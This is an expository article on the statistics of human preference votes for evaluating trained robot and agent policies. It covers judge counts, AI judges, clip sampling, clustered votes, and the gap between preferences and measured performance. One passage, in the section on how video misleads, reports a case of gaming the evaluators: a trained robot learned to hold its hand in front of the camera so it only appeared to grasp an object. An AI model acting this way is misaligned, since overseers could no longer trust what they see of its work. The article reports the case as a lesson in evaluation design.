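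More elaborate sequential tests let the evaluator check the results after every observation. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP to compare the success rates of two robot policies, where someone has to reset the scene for every trial. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%, and the largest number of trials they will run. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over those trials. For each stage, it then computes which combinations of successes are extreme enough to justify stopping, while keeping the total risk of a false positive within the amount allowed so far, whatever success rate the two policies share. If the results never become extreme enough, the test ends without a decision.

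In one experiment, two policies folded a towel successfully in 56% and 92% of 50 attempts each. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 attempts with each policy. In another, two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 attempts, and neither STEP nor the two earlier sequential methods that Snyder and colleagues tried could reach a decision. STEP's advantage over those methods was larger in a simulated cube-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials per policy, while the other two methods needed 329 and 417.

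One of those methods stays valid however long the test runs, whereas STEP requires a maximum length. Snyder and colleagues found that this freedom reduces statistical power in close comparisons, and most researchers have a budget that limits the test anyway. A preference test is simpler than the problem STEP solves, because each vote already compares A with B and the only null hypothesis is a 50% share. For 20 judges and two looks at the data, a researcher can work out the thresholds in a spreadsheet.

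### Can AI judges replace some of the people?

Power calculations often call for more judges than a laboratory can recruit, and a model that can process video will compare two clips for very little money. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to rank robot policies. The model first describes each clip, including aspects such as smoothness and progress on the task. It then compares the two descriptions, with the clips randomly assigned to positions A and B, and has to pick one.

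A model's verdicts estimate how often the model picks each behaviour, which may differ from how often people prefer it. If 70% of people prefer A and the model picks B 60% of the time, a thousand verdicts will only establish more firmly that the model picks B more often.

Repeated verdicts from one AI model on the same pair are not separate opinions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI models judge pairs of chatbot answers, and gave each model 500 of the pairs three times. Depending on the model, all three verdicts matched for 81% to 100% of pairs. If researchers added 20 verdicts from one such model to the jumping vote, and all of them favoured ICPL, the count would become 37 of 40. The p-value would fall from 0.0026 to about 0.00000002, although no more people had watched the clips.

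Han and Kim mainly asked whether AI judges reach the same conclusions as people about which of two chatbots is better. They used 4,000 pairs of answers, each with an existing vote from a user of a public comparison site. The human votes showed a significant preference for one chatbot in 23 pairs of chatbots. Two small, cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, favoured the same chatbot as the human votes in 22 of those 23 pairs. Twenty-five AI verdicts were enough to identify that chatbot reliably in those 22 cases, while eight of the 23 pairs required 50 or more human votes.

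Another small model, GPT-6 Luna, reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs of chatbots but agreed with people on only seven, no better than chance. Two larger models from Haiku's maker matched the human votes less well than Haiku did, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for a human panel. Matching the voters also doesn't prove that a model's verdicts are correct. Without the human votes, a researcher could not have known which of the five models to trust. Checking one AI judge against another helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes, and it left just eight of the 23 comparisons with any conclusion.

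These were text comparisons, and there is less evidence on video. In *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), a study of systems that generate videos, three people compared each of 600 pairs. In five of the six categories, an AI judge agreed with their majority in 88% to 100% of cases. In the sixth, which required knowing how a procedure is carried out, agreement was 72%. That category may be the closest to judging an agent, since someone has to know how a jump works to notice that one is wrong.

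Researchers can use human votes to correct an AI judge's bias. Suppose that people have voted on n pairs of clips and the AI has judged those pairs as well as a much larger number without human votes. The corrected estimate of the human preference share is

h + w(a_all − a_n)

where h is the share of human votes for A, a_n is the AI's share on the same n pairs, and a_all is its share on all the pairs. If the pairs that people saw happened to be unusually kind to A, the AI's verdicts will tend to show it, because a_n will be higher than a_all, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight w depends on how closely the AI's verdicts follow the human votes. A constant bias in the AI cancels out because it affects both of its shares equally.

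With the best weight and an unlimited supply of AI verdicts, n human votes are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) human votes alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI votes across pairs. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly double the effective number of human votes, but 0.3 would add only 10%. The gain in practice may be closer to 10%, since the typical AI judge in Han and Kim's study had a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.22 with individual human votes, where 1 is perfect. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested a similar correction on 5,360 comparisons and found only a marginal improvement, because the model's preferences were weakly correlated with people's. A version that first looked for comparisons on which the model and people tended to agree did better.

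Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its verdicts with human labels can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was smaller still. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that corrected AI verdicts can be more precise than human votes alone, but only for some combinations of the judge's error rates and the true share. Some human votes are still needed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that an AI judge's comparisons alone can't separate the quality of the items from the judge's preferences about presentation, although a few trusted labels can test an assumption about those preferences.

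None of these corrections helps with a single pair of clips, because AI judges can reduce the number of human votes needed only when a study has many pairs. All 20 people in the jumping vote watched the same two videos, so an AI judge would have given one verdict to compare with all 20 votes. Since that verdict would be the same for every vote, it couldn't correlate with them, and the formula would give it no weight.

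It is clearer to report AI and human judgements separately, as *ROOT* (2026) does in a study of simulated robots that learn unusual gaits. Three AI models score each robot's posture and coordination from 1 to 5, and people separately compare pairs of videos in random order. Reporting both results lets readers see any disagreement that a pooled count would hide.

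## From two clips to two methods

The p-value and confidence interval for the jumping vote describe how 20 other people might have voted on the same two videos. They leave out what would have happened if the researchers had trained new agents and recorded new videos. Whether this matters depends on which of four claims the researchers want to make:

1. **These two clips.** People prefer this video to that one. To check this, researchers need only new judges.
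2. **These two policies.** People prefer how this trained agent behaves to how that one does. The check also needs new recordings of the same two agents.
3. **These two methods on this task.** Agents trained with method A tend to be preferred to agents trained with method B. Here researchers have to run both methods again.
4. **These two methods in general.** The preference also holds on other tasks, so researchers have to run both methods on those as well.

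A test in which twenty people judge one pair of clips samples many people, but only one clip of each policy, one policy from each method and one task. It therefore can't show how much clips, training runs or tasks vary.

### Equal methods and lopsided votes

Suppose two methods, A and B, are equally good on average, but their agents vary so much that the share of people who prefer A's clip changes from one pair of clips to the next. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every share from 0 to 100% is equally common among the pairs.

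A researcher trains one agent with each method, records one clip of each and shows the pair to 20 judges. All 21 vote counts are then equally likely, as they were under the uniform prior in the Bayesian calculation. Eight of them (0 to 3 and 17 to 20) are splits of 17 to 3 or wider, so equal methods produce such a split in 8 of 21 tests, or 38%.

Now suppose that each of the 20 judges sees a different pair, made from newly trained agents. Before a judge's pair is known, the chance of a vote for A is the average share, 50%. The votes are independent, so they behave like 20 tosses of a fair coin, and a split of 17 to 3 or wider occurs in 0.26% of tests. The binomial test is therefore valid for comparing the methods, however widely the pairs vary.

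With a single pair, recruiting more judges makes a false conclusion about the methods more likely:

| Judges of one pair | Smallest significant majority | Tests with a significant result when the methods are equal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 6 | 29% |
| 20 | 15 | 57% |
| 100 | 61 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 1,045 | 96% |

Most of these results are correct about the clips. Viewers rarely split exactly 50/50 between two clips, and a large panel can detect even a slight preference. Researchers go wrong when they treat a preference for one video as a preference for the method that produced it.

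The uniform spread is a fairly extreme assumption. The next table shows the effect of smaller spreads, using bell-shaped beta distributions centred on 50%.

| Range that contains 95% of pairs' shares | 17 to 3 or wider | Significant (15 to 5 or wider) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5% to 97.5% (uniform) | 38% | 57% |
| 9% to 91% | 21% | 42% |
| 21% to 79% | 7.5% | 24% |
| 29% to 71% | 3.0% | 15% |
| Every pair at 50% | 0.26% | 4.1% |

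Even in the fourth row, where most pairs divide people fairly evenly, a split like ICPL's is more than ten times as common as the binomial test implies. Adding judges still makes the problem worse, and with 2,000 judges the 15% in that row rises to about 84%.

The spread for jumping humanoids is unknown because the vote used only one pair. I expect it to be wide among unselected clips, since most of the agents did some version of the leg-lift jump and a few used both legs. A pair with one of each could draw a nearly unanimous vote for whichever method happened to produce the two-legged jump. Yu and colleagues picked the best video on each side, which probably narrows the spread by removing the worst failures.

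### Stimuli as a sample

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments with words. In 1973 Herbert Clark objected that language researchers tested their results against the variation between people but ignored the variation between words. They drew conclusions about language in general but treated words as a fixed effect, which limits a conclusion to the words in the study. Treating words as a random effect means regarding them as a sample from a larger population.

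Neuroscientists often record many neurons in very few animals. *What to do if N is two?* (2021) points out that a test across those neurons supports conclusions only about the animals they came from, whether there was one or several. Likewise, a test across judges supports conclusions only about the clips they watched.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation between people or between items, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. For a 5% test, that is a false positive rate of at least 50%, close to the 57% for 20 judges of one pair under the uniform spread.

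An analysis that allows for both kinds of variation avoids these false positives, but it can't make up for a shortage of stimuli. Judd, Westfall and Kenny analysed this problem in 2014 and reviewed it in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017). When the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, which may be far below 100%. In one of their examples, eight stimuli account for 30% of the variation in responses, and the difference to be detected between two conditions is medium-sized. Their formula puts the ceiling at about 20%. With 32 stimuli that account for only 10% of the variation, the ceiling is about 99%.

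Judd and colleagues write that many researchers find this surprising, because they assume that adding participants will eventually give adequate power. They cite a research area where the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same limit for experimental psychology and neuroscience. A vote on one pair of clips is the extreme case, because a single pair provides no way to estimate the variation between pairs.

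Clark's argument also suggests a remedy, which is to give every participant different stimuli. Psychological Statistics' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* explains that the ordinary test is then correct. This is why the binomial test works for 20 judges with 20 independent pairs.

For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers repeating a study use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original study had. If another laboratory showed Yu and colleagues' two videos to 20 new people and got 17 to 3 again, the result would confirm which of the two videos people prefer but provide no new evidence about what ICPL usually produces.

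### What one pair can prove

If the judges' preference is real, the vote supports the claim that ICPL can produce a jump that people prefer to the best one found with OpenLoop. One good clip is enough to show that this is possible, so no sample of training runs is needed. This is useful to know for a task without a score.

But this claim doesn't rank the methods. In the example with equal methods, each can produce clips that people prefer to some of the other's, but a researcher who tests one pair will get evidence of this for only one method.

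The evidence for ICPL is somewhat stronger than that, because OpenLoop had 180 attempts. If each attempt had a 1.7% chance of producing a jump as good as ICPL's, the chance of getting none in 180 independent attempts would be 0.983^180, or about 5%. The search therefore suggests that OpenLoop rarely produces such a jump, provided the volunteer would have recognised one. It does not show how often ICPL produces one. If ICPL succeeded only once in 50 experiments, it would be of little use, because each experiment takes two to three days.

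### How much training runs differ

Two agents trained by the same method can behave very differently, because training starts from random settings and involves random choices. A number called the seed controls this randomness. In *Task Tokens*, Vainshtein, Rimon and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids with several methods, using five seeds for each. One task was a long jump, which counted as a success if the humanoid cleared more than 1.5 metres.

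With PPO, a standard training algorithm that ICPL also uses, the average success rate across five seeds was 61.9%, with a standard deviation of 52.3 points. That is practically the largest standard deviation possible for five percentages with that average, so three of the agents succeeded almost every time and the other two almost always failed.

Those five agents form ten pairs, six of which match an agent that can do the long jump with one that can't. If researchers recorded a clip of each agent in a pair and held a vote, they would probably get a large majority for most of those six pairs, even though the same method produced both agents.

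Training results do not always vary this much. When the humanoid had to knock over a target, the five PPO agents averaged a success rate of 81.4%, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation for each method and task. Success rates are only a rough guide to preferences, because two agents that both clear 1.5 metres may look quite different doing it.

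ICPL has another source of variation, because the language model writes a different reward function each time. In one of the running experiments, ICPL's six first-round agents, all produced from the same instruction, scored 0.593, 2.744, 4.520, 0.192, 2.517 and 5.937. The best score was about 30 times the worst.

Results also vary between tasks. Vainshtein and colleagues asked people which humanoid moved most like a human. Their method beat an untrained version that relied on hand-written instructions 95% of the time at walking in a given direction, but only 53% of the time at reaching for a point. A researcher who had tested only walking might have expected a strong preference on both tasks.

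### Best, typical and random clips

Researchers with many training runs still have to choose which clips to show. A randomly chosen clip from a randomly chosen run represents what someone would get by using the method once. The best of many clips represents what someone could get by running the method repeatedly and keeping the best result. A typical clip, such as the one with the median score, fairly represents ordinary performance but hides how often the method fails.

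These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same two methods. On the running task, ICPL with human feedback and OpenLoop almost tied, at 8.392 and 8.306, but each score was the best of five experiments. The standard deviations between experiments were 0.53 and 1.63. If scores are roughly normal, the best of five tends to be 1.16 standard deviations above the average, so the average experiment would have scored about 7.8 with ICPL and 6.4 with OpenLoop. These rough estimates suggest that ICPL's advantage may be much larger for someone who can run only one experiment.

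A comparison of best clips is fair only if both sides searched equally hard. Suppose that two methods are identical, and researchers pick the best of m clips from one and the best of k clips from the other. Each of the m + k clips is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first method has the better finalist with probability

m / (m + k)

If one method gets 180 attempts and the other gets 30, the first has the better finalist 86% of the time. A panel that reliably recognised the better clip would then favour the method with more attempts in most tests.

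For the jumping vote, OpenLoop's search covered 180 videos, but it is unclear how many ICPL's covered. The successful experiment ran for six rounds of six videos, and two volunteers worked on the task. Yu and colleagues mention five experiments per volunteer, but this may apply only to the other tasks. The table shows how often ICPL would have had the better finalist if human feedback made no difference and the volunteers always found the best clip.

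| Possible ICPL search | Videos | Chance that ICPL has the better finalist |
|---|---:|---:|
| One experiment | 36 | 17% |
| One experiment by each volunteer | 72 | 29% |
| Five experiments in total | 180 | 50% |
| Five experiments by each volunteer | 360 | 67% |

In the first two cases, ICPL won despite a smaller search, which makes its result more impressive. In the last case it had an unfair advantage, but the odds in its favour were only two to one. Unequal search alone therefore doesn't convincingly explain the vote, although either side could still have got an unusually good clip by chance.

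The number of videos is also only one way to measure a search. Yu and colleagues' counting method gives 59 human comparisons for a six-round ICPL experiment and 179 for finding the best of 180 OpenLoop videos. Researchers who want to match two searches must decide whether to equalise training runs, human effort or time, and should report all three.

### Clustered votes

Using more clips usually means asking each judge to vote several times. Votes from one judge tend to be similar, because someone who cares about smooth movement will keep favouring the smoother method. Such votes are clustered and carry less information than the same number of votes from different people.

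The design effect measures the loss. If each judge casts m votes, and r is the correlation between two votes by the same judge, it is

1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent votes. If 20 judges cast 10 votes each and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 votes are as informative as about 71 independent ones.

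Ignoring this can change a conclusion. If method A gets 120 of the 200 votes, the binomial test gives a p-value of 0.006. If those 200 votes are equivalent to only 71 independent votes, the same 60% share gives a p-value of about 0.09. Collecting more votes from the same 20 judges helps only up to a point, because with r = 0.2 their votes can never be equivalent to more than 20/0.2 = 100 independent votes.

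The same formula applies to votes that share a pair of clips. Here r is the variance of the preference share across pairs, divided by the variance of a single vote. Under the uniform spread, these variances are 1/12 and 1/4, so r is 1/3. Twenty votes on one pair then have a design effect of 1 + 19/3 = 7.3, so they are equivalent to 2.7 votes on separate pairs, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above three.

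In *VisualTalk-Bench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared four systems that answer questions with a video of an avatar explaining a chart or diagram. The 2,020 ratings were heavily clustered by judge because they came from 26 people, who rated many videos on three scales each. Zhang and colleagues say so plainly, and they report only averages and vote shares, without significance tests.

They also collected 185 answers about which video people preferred overall. Eight of the 26 people completed all 12 requests in the questionnaire, so those eight probably supplied about half of the answers. Uneven contributions increase the design effect, because the most active judges count for more. With r = 0.2, the 185 answers would be worth roughly 73 independent ones. Their own system had a clear lead among these viewers, with 76 of the 181 usable answers (42%) to the runner-up's 34.

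### A study with many clips

*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sampled clips much more thoroughly than the jumping vote did. The paper's system, HOCALT, converts videos of a person doing a task into robot-arm movements. The paper compared it with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot directly using virtual-reality controllers.

For each of 11 tasks, Shi and colleagues took 15 clips from each method. They paired the clips at random in three rounds, using each clip once per round and never repeating a pair. This gave 45 pairs per task. Ten judges, who didn't know which method produced each clip, saw the pairs side by side in random order. At least six judges evaluated each clip, and no judge saw the same clip twice.

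HOCALT won 69.7% of comparisons, or 80.4% excluding ties. Unlike in a test with a single pair, one lucky clip could not have produced this result. Pairing clips repeatedly also reduces the influence of unlucky match-ups, such as a good HOCALT clip meeting an even better rival. But it adds no new clips, and each method had only 15 per task.

The number of judges is a tighter limit. The design implies at least 990 votes, or about 99 per judge. If r were 0.2, those votes would be worth about 48 independent ones, and adding clips could never raise that figure above 50. Shi and colleagues appropriately limit their conclusion to "the participants and clips evaluated".

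They also used only clips in which the robot succeeded. This makes sense for comparing the quality of demonstrations, since they would discard failures anyway. But the result doesn't show which method people would prefer if they also saw failures, and HOCALT's movements succeeded in only 82.5% of attempts on average.

### A model with judges and clips

Design effects become awkward when votes share both judges and clips. Judd and colleagues recommend mixed models, which estimate each source of variation separately. For preference votes, a simple version is

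log-odds that judge j picks clip k of method A over clip l of method B = θ + u_j + a_k − b_l

Here θ is the average preference for method A, and u_j is how much more judge j favours A than the average judge does. The term a_k is how much better clip k is than A's average clip, and b_l is the same measure for clip l of method B. The model treats u_j, a_k and b_l as random draws with an average of zero, and estimates how widely each varies. Researchers can add the order effect δ from the earlier model and, if they have several clips of each policy, a term for each policy.

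With only one pair of clips, every vote depends on θ + a_1 − b_1. More judges give a more precise estimate of this sum, but they can't separate the preference for the method, θ, from the luck of the two clips, a_1 − b_1. With several pairs, the model can estimate the uncertainty in θ from the differences between them.

A model with many terms needs a lot of data, and with only a handful of clips it will estimate the variation between clips poorly. A simpler method is to calculate A's share of the votes for each independent pair and treat those shares as the data. This discards some information but makes the real sample size obvious.

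### Spreading 20 votes over more pairs

Researchers can learn more about the methods from the same 20 judges by showing them more pairs. The table shows how many independent votes their 20 votes are worth if each judge votes once and every pair comes from newly trained agents.

| Arrangement | Uniform spread | Narrower spread (95% of shares between 29% and 71%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 pair, 20 judges | 2.7 | 10.5 |
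| 5 pairs, 4 judges each | 10 | 17.5 |
| 10 pairs, 2 judges each | 15 | 19.1 |
| 20 pairs, 1 judge each | 20 | 20 |

Twenty pairs are best if training requires few resources. Ten pairs are nearly as good, and they let one judge see A first and the other see B first for every pair. Starting both agents in a pair from the same position, as the BASALT contest did, removes some of the remaining variation.

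One ICPL experiment takes days, so even ten runs may be too many. Five would still be a large improvement, and Yu and colleagues had already run five OpenLoop experiments. A volunteer could have picked the best video from each of those and from each of five ICPL experiments, making five pairs. If researchers only count which method won each pair, five pairs are too few for a significant result, as with five judges, but six pairs are enough if one method wins them all.

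## What a preference says about quality

A vote over many independent pairs of clips can show that people tend to pick one method's behaviour over the other's. Researchers may take a majority to show that people like the behaviour, that it looks human, that it does the task better, or that it is safer. A clip can win on one of these criteria and lose on another, so whether the vote shows that a method is better depends on what "better" means and what the judges were asked.

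| Claim | A question that addresses it | Evidence to collect besides the vote |
|---|---|---|
| People like it | "Which do you prefer?" | Reasons for the choice |
| It looks human | "Which moves more like a real person?" | Votes against clips of real people |
| It does the task better | "Which ran faster?" | Speed or success rate over many attempts |
| It is safer | "Which looks more likely to fall?" | Falls, forces and recovery from pushes |

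The last question is only about how safe the behaviour looks. When judges are asked "Which do you prefer?", each decides which quality matters, so a majority may include people who in effect answered different questions.

### The Eureka vote

The Eureka test is a good example because the researchers also had a score. In Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), as in ICPL, a language model writes reward functions and revises them over several rounds. In the standard version, the computer scores each trained agent and the language model uses those scores to guide its revisions. For a running humanoid, the score was forward speed.

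The researchers also tried replacing the automatic feedback with a person's comments. The language model wrote one reward function per round, and the person described what the resulting humanoid did. The first seemed to do a forward squat jump, the second walked like a duck with its torso low, and the third hopped on one foot. Each time, the person asked for something closer to running, and from the second round on they also asked for an upright posture. The model had dropped a penalty for a low torso, and a fourth comment asked it to restore that penalty.

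Twenty students then watched two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with comments and one of the best humanoid from the standard version. The students had varying familiarity with this kind of training but no part in the research. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with comments and five preferred the other, which is just enough for statistical significance. The preferred humanoid was 26% slower, running at 5.58 compared with 7.53 for the other.

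People preferred the slower runner, which is the worse one if the task is to run as fast as possible. But Ma, Liang and colleagues used the experiment to pursue qualities such as "running with natural gait", which are hard to write as a score. The vote is reasonable evidence that people liked the new gait, and perhaps that it looked more natural to them. The paper doesn't give the exact question, so it's hard to tell which of these the vote measured.

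Thurstone's model shows why one vote can't separate them. Suppose that a judge's impression of each clip is a weighted sum of its qualities. The gap between the two clips is then

S_A − S_B = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

where each Δ is the difference in one quality, such as speed or smoothness, and each w is how much judges care about it. A share of 75% corresponds to a total gap of 0.67σ_D. If the students noticed the difference in speed and counted it against the slower humanoid, its other qualities must have been worth more than 0.67σ_D to them. The vote estimates only the total, so it could mean that the students cared little about speed, or that they cared a lot and found the faster gait very ugly.

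### What "safer" would require

Ma, Liang and colleagues also write that the humanoid trained with comments has a "safer and more stable gait, as instructed by the human." They present this as a qualitative observation, without a count of falls or a record of forces to support it. The person giving comments asked for upright running and never mentioned safety or stability. Running upright may have made the humanoid less stable, since a crouching body has a lower centre of mass and is usually harder to tip over. But slower running may well be gentler on the joints, so the claim could still be true.

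At least three measurements would bear on it:

- **Falls.** Researchers could run each policy many times from varied starting positions and count how often it falls. One clip without a fall is weak evidence, because a policy that falls in 20% of attempts will produce such a clip 80% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a policy falls in fewer than 1% of attempts, they would need 299 attempts in a row without a fall.
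- **Forces.** High forces at the feet and joints could damage a real robot. The simulator already supplied both to the agent as part of its observations, so the researchers could have recorded the peaks without adding any sensors.
- **Recovery from pushes.** The simulator can shove the humanoid from random directions with a fixed force, and researchers can count how often it keeps running. A gait that looks steady on flat ground may fail this test.

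Comparing two fall rates takes more attempts than judging one. Researchers would need about 435 attempts with each policy to distinguish a 5% fall rate from a 10% one with 80% power. That would be a lot of work with a physical robot but little work in a simulator that runs many copies of the task at once.

Speed complicates the comparison, because an agent that stands still will rarely fall. The slower humanoid might have lower forces only because it is slower, and the faster one might match it if it slowed down. Researchers could measure both policies at the same speed, or report speed and safety together and let readers judge the trade-off. Even then, good results in a simulator would not guarantee that a physical robot is safe.

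### How video misleads

Video can mislead judges even about qualities they are trying to assess. Yu and colleagues describe how the ICPL volunteer picked a running humanoid that scored 4.52 over one that scored 5.94. The volunteer first eliminated two humanoids that mostly spun around, then compared how quickly the other four left the picture and correctly judged two of them slower. The remaining two ran in slightly different directions, which changed how long they stayed in view, and the volunteer chose the wrong one.

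This was an error about speed, not a difference in taste. It was fairly mild, because the volunteer had rejected the four worst policies and usually made choices close to those based on the scores. The volunteer erred again in the fourth round, choosing a policy that scored 6.363 when the best scored 6.813, but the final result was still much faster than the first.

Other tasks are harder to judge by watching. In the robot-dog task that Yu and colleagues left out, a dog walking smoothly to the left looks fine to a viewer who doesn't know it was told to go right. But people could judge a robot hand that had to turn an object to match a target orientation shown nearby. Although they had trouble estimating the exact angle, a new target appeared after each success, so they could watch how often the target changed.

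The camera angle can also make a complete failure look like success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on its work with Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

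In that case, human choices drove the training, so any behaviour that fooled the viewers earned reward and became more common. A vote held after training doesn't change the policy, but selection by video can still favour behaviours whose flaws can't be seen from the camera's position. ICPL's volunteer chose from videos in every round and could have kept a reward function that produced a jump that looked good only from that position. A panel of any size watching from the same position would have missed the flaw too. Nothing suggests that this happened with the jumping humanoid.

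### Preferences compared with performance

Recent robotics studies have collected both preferences and performance scores for the same behaviour. In *RoboArena*, evaluators ran two policies on a physical robot and gave each a progress score from 0 to 100. They also said which policy they preferred, on any grounds, and why. They regularly gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

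The preferences still produced a good ranking of performance. The researchers scored all seven policies on every task, using 4,284 attempts, and treated the average progress scores as the reference. Rankings based on pairwise preferences matched this reference better than a conventional evaluation on a fixed set of tasks did. Part of the agreement may arise because evaluators supplied both the preferences and the progress scores, so a reference based on sensors would be a stricter test.

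Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGrade*, show more closely where preferences and performance part. They assembled about 2,300 recordings of robots handling objects and scored each attempt from 0 to 5:

score = B − H − R − U

Here B is 5 if the robot completes the task and 4p otherwise, where p is the fraction of steps achieved. H deducts 0.5 for minor harm, such as a small collision, and 2 for severe harm. R deducts 0.5 for one or two repeated attempts at a step and 1 for three or more. U deducts 1 if the robot fails and can't recover from its final position without help. The score can't go below 0, or below 1 if the robot made any progress. A robot that installs a cylinder cleanly gets 5, while one that drops it and tries again gets 4.

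Two judges independently compared 200 pairs of these recordings. They agreed with each other on 88% of pairs and with the score on an average of 80%. When Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, they found that the judges had sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events. The judges had also considered speed, which the score leaves out, so some disagreements came from the score's narrow definition of quality.

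Navasardyan and colleagues also applied their score to the RoboArena comparisons. When one robot had succeeded and the other had failed, the score agreed with the evaluators' preferences 91% of the time. When both had succeeded and the evaluators called them equivalent, the score agreed with the evaluators only 35% of the time, mainly because it deducted points for retries and minor harm. Preferences therefore seem to be a good guide to performance when one agent visibly fails, but a poor guide to small amounts of harm when both succeed.

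In a smaller exercise, one reviewer ranked 10 to 15 attempts at each of three tasks. Among the successful attempts, higher rankings had a correlation of 0.78 with fewer retries but only 0.27 with less severe harm. One person's rankings can't establish how people in general judge robots, but they suggest that a reviewer can care about clumsiness without giving much weight to damage. That would be a problem for anyone who uses preferences as evidence of safety.

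The harm labels also have limits, because most came from the same kind of video that judges watch. A language model labelled the recordings first, and people reviewed about half of the labels. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that an obstructed view or a low frame rate can hide brief events.

A simulated experiment avoided this problem by detecting collisions, drops and toppled objects from contact forces and object positions. One set of policies placed the right object in a basket in 99.2% of test scenes on average, but caused at least one harmful event in 30.4% of them. A panel shown only whether the object reached the basket would have learned almost nothing about how safely the policies moved it.

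People can also notice things that scores don't measure. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short animations of simulated robots, with each segment's score displayed above it. The paper reports that in one kind of comparison most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring segment, because movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. Displaying scores would normally be a serious flaw in a preference test because it can bias the choice, but here it makes the disagreement more convincing, since the volunteers saw which segment had scored higher and still chose the other.

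ICPL offers a rough estimate of how much performance people lose by choosing agents from video. Yu and colleagues ran five tasks twice, once with volunteers picking the best agents and once with a computer picking them by score. The volunteers' final agents scored 4% to 19% lower on four tasks and slightly higher on the fifth. The estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments used different versions of the language model and the results varied a lot between runs.

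### What people take as human

Whether an agent looks human is harder to check than its speed, because there is no score to compare people's judgements with. One solution is to pair each agent with a recording of a real person. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) did this for three AI agents that had to reach a target in a 3D video game. The "symbolic" agent received a simplified description of its surroundings, and the "hybrid" agent also received images. The "reward-shaping" agent was a version of the hybrid with finer control over its turns and penalties for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly.

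All three reached the target in about 12 seconds, so differences in skill could not explain differences in the votes. Online judges compared one of the agents with a human player in six pairs of side-by-side videos. For each pair, they answered "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?", gave a reason, and rated their certainty. Milani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the judge picked the human player.

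| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct answers | Median uncertainty (lower means more certain) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 1.92 |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 50% | 2.17 |

A typical judge identified the human player in five of six pairs against the first two agents, but in only three of six against the reward-shaping agent. Milani and colleagues conclude that the reward-shaping agent passed the test, because the 95% confidence interval for the median included 50%. That interval ran from 50% to 50%, which makes the result look more exact than it is, because with six pairs a judge's score can only be a multiple of one sixth. If every judge had a 57% chance of being right on each pair, the typical judge would still get three of six. All the judges of a given agent also saw the same six pairs, so the result depends partly on which clips the researchers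 drew.

Milani and colleagues analysed 395 reasons that judges gave and found that they most often mentioned smooth movement, a clear goal and sensible responses to the surroundings. Judges usually took these as signs of a human, and their absence as a sign of a machine.

Judges disagreed about what smooth movement indicated. Those who got more than 80% of their answers right more often described it as human, while less accurate judges more often treated it as a sign of AI. Some people apparently expect machines to be clumsy, and others expect them to be too perfect. Two judges could therefore see the same difference between two clips and vote differently. Familiarity with video games did not predict who would be right.

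Judges' certainty was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They reported the same median uncertainty for the symbolic and reward-shaping agents, although they were right far more often about the symbolic agent. Milani and colleagues suspect that the symbolic agent's shorter clips made judges less certain. Asking judges how clear a difference was can still reveal guessing, but a confident answer about what looks human may be wrong.

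Judges also interpreted the question differently. It asked about how people move in the real world, and one judge pointed out that jumping down so far would badly hurt a real person. Another thought that bumping into a wall looked human, because players do it when they look away from the screen. In a sample of 53 answers, only two were clearly about real-world movement, 11 were about how people play games, and the other 40 were unclear. Milani and colleagues suspect that their earlier questions about gaming experience had steered judges towards thinking about how people play.

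### When the impression is the goal

These problems matter less when the goal is to make a particular impression on people. If a film studio wants a character whose jump looks human to an audience, a panel that represents the audience is close to a direct test. A formula based on height or joint angles would only be an estimate of the panel's choice. If the formula and a well-run vote disagreed, the studio would have good reason to trust the vote.

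Two examples support this. A person had to reject the leg-lift jump before ICPL could find something better. OpenAI reports that an agent learned to do a simulated backflip after a person spent less than an hour making about 900 choices between clips. The researchers also spent two hours writing their own reward function, which produced a flip they considered much less elegant.

A person can also want something different from what the usual score rewards. OpenAI trained an agent in a racing game to keep level with other cars, although the game awards points for passing them. Someone evaluating that agent by the game's score would conclude that it had failed, even though it was doing what its trainers wanted.

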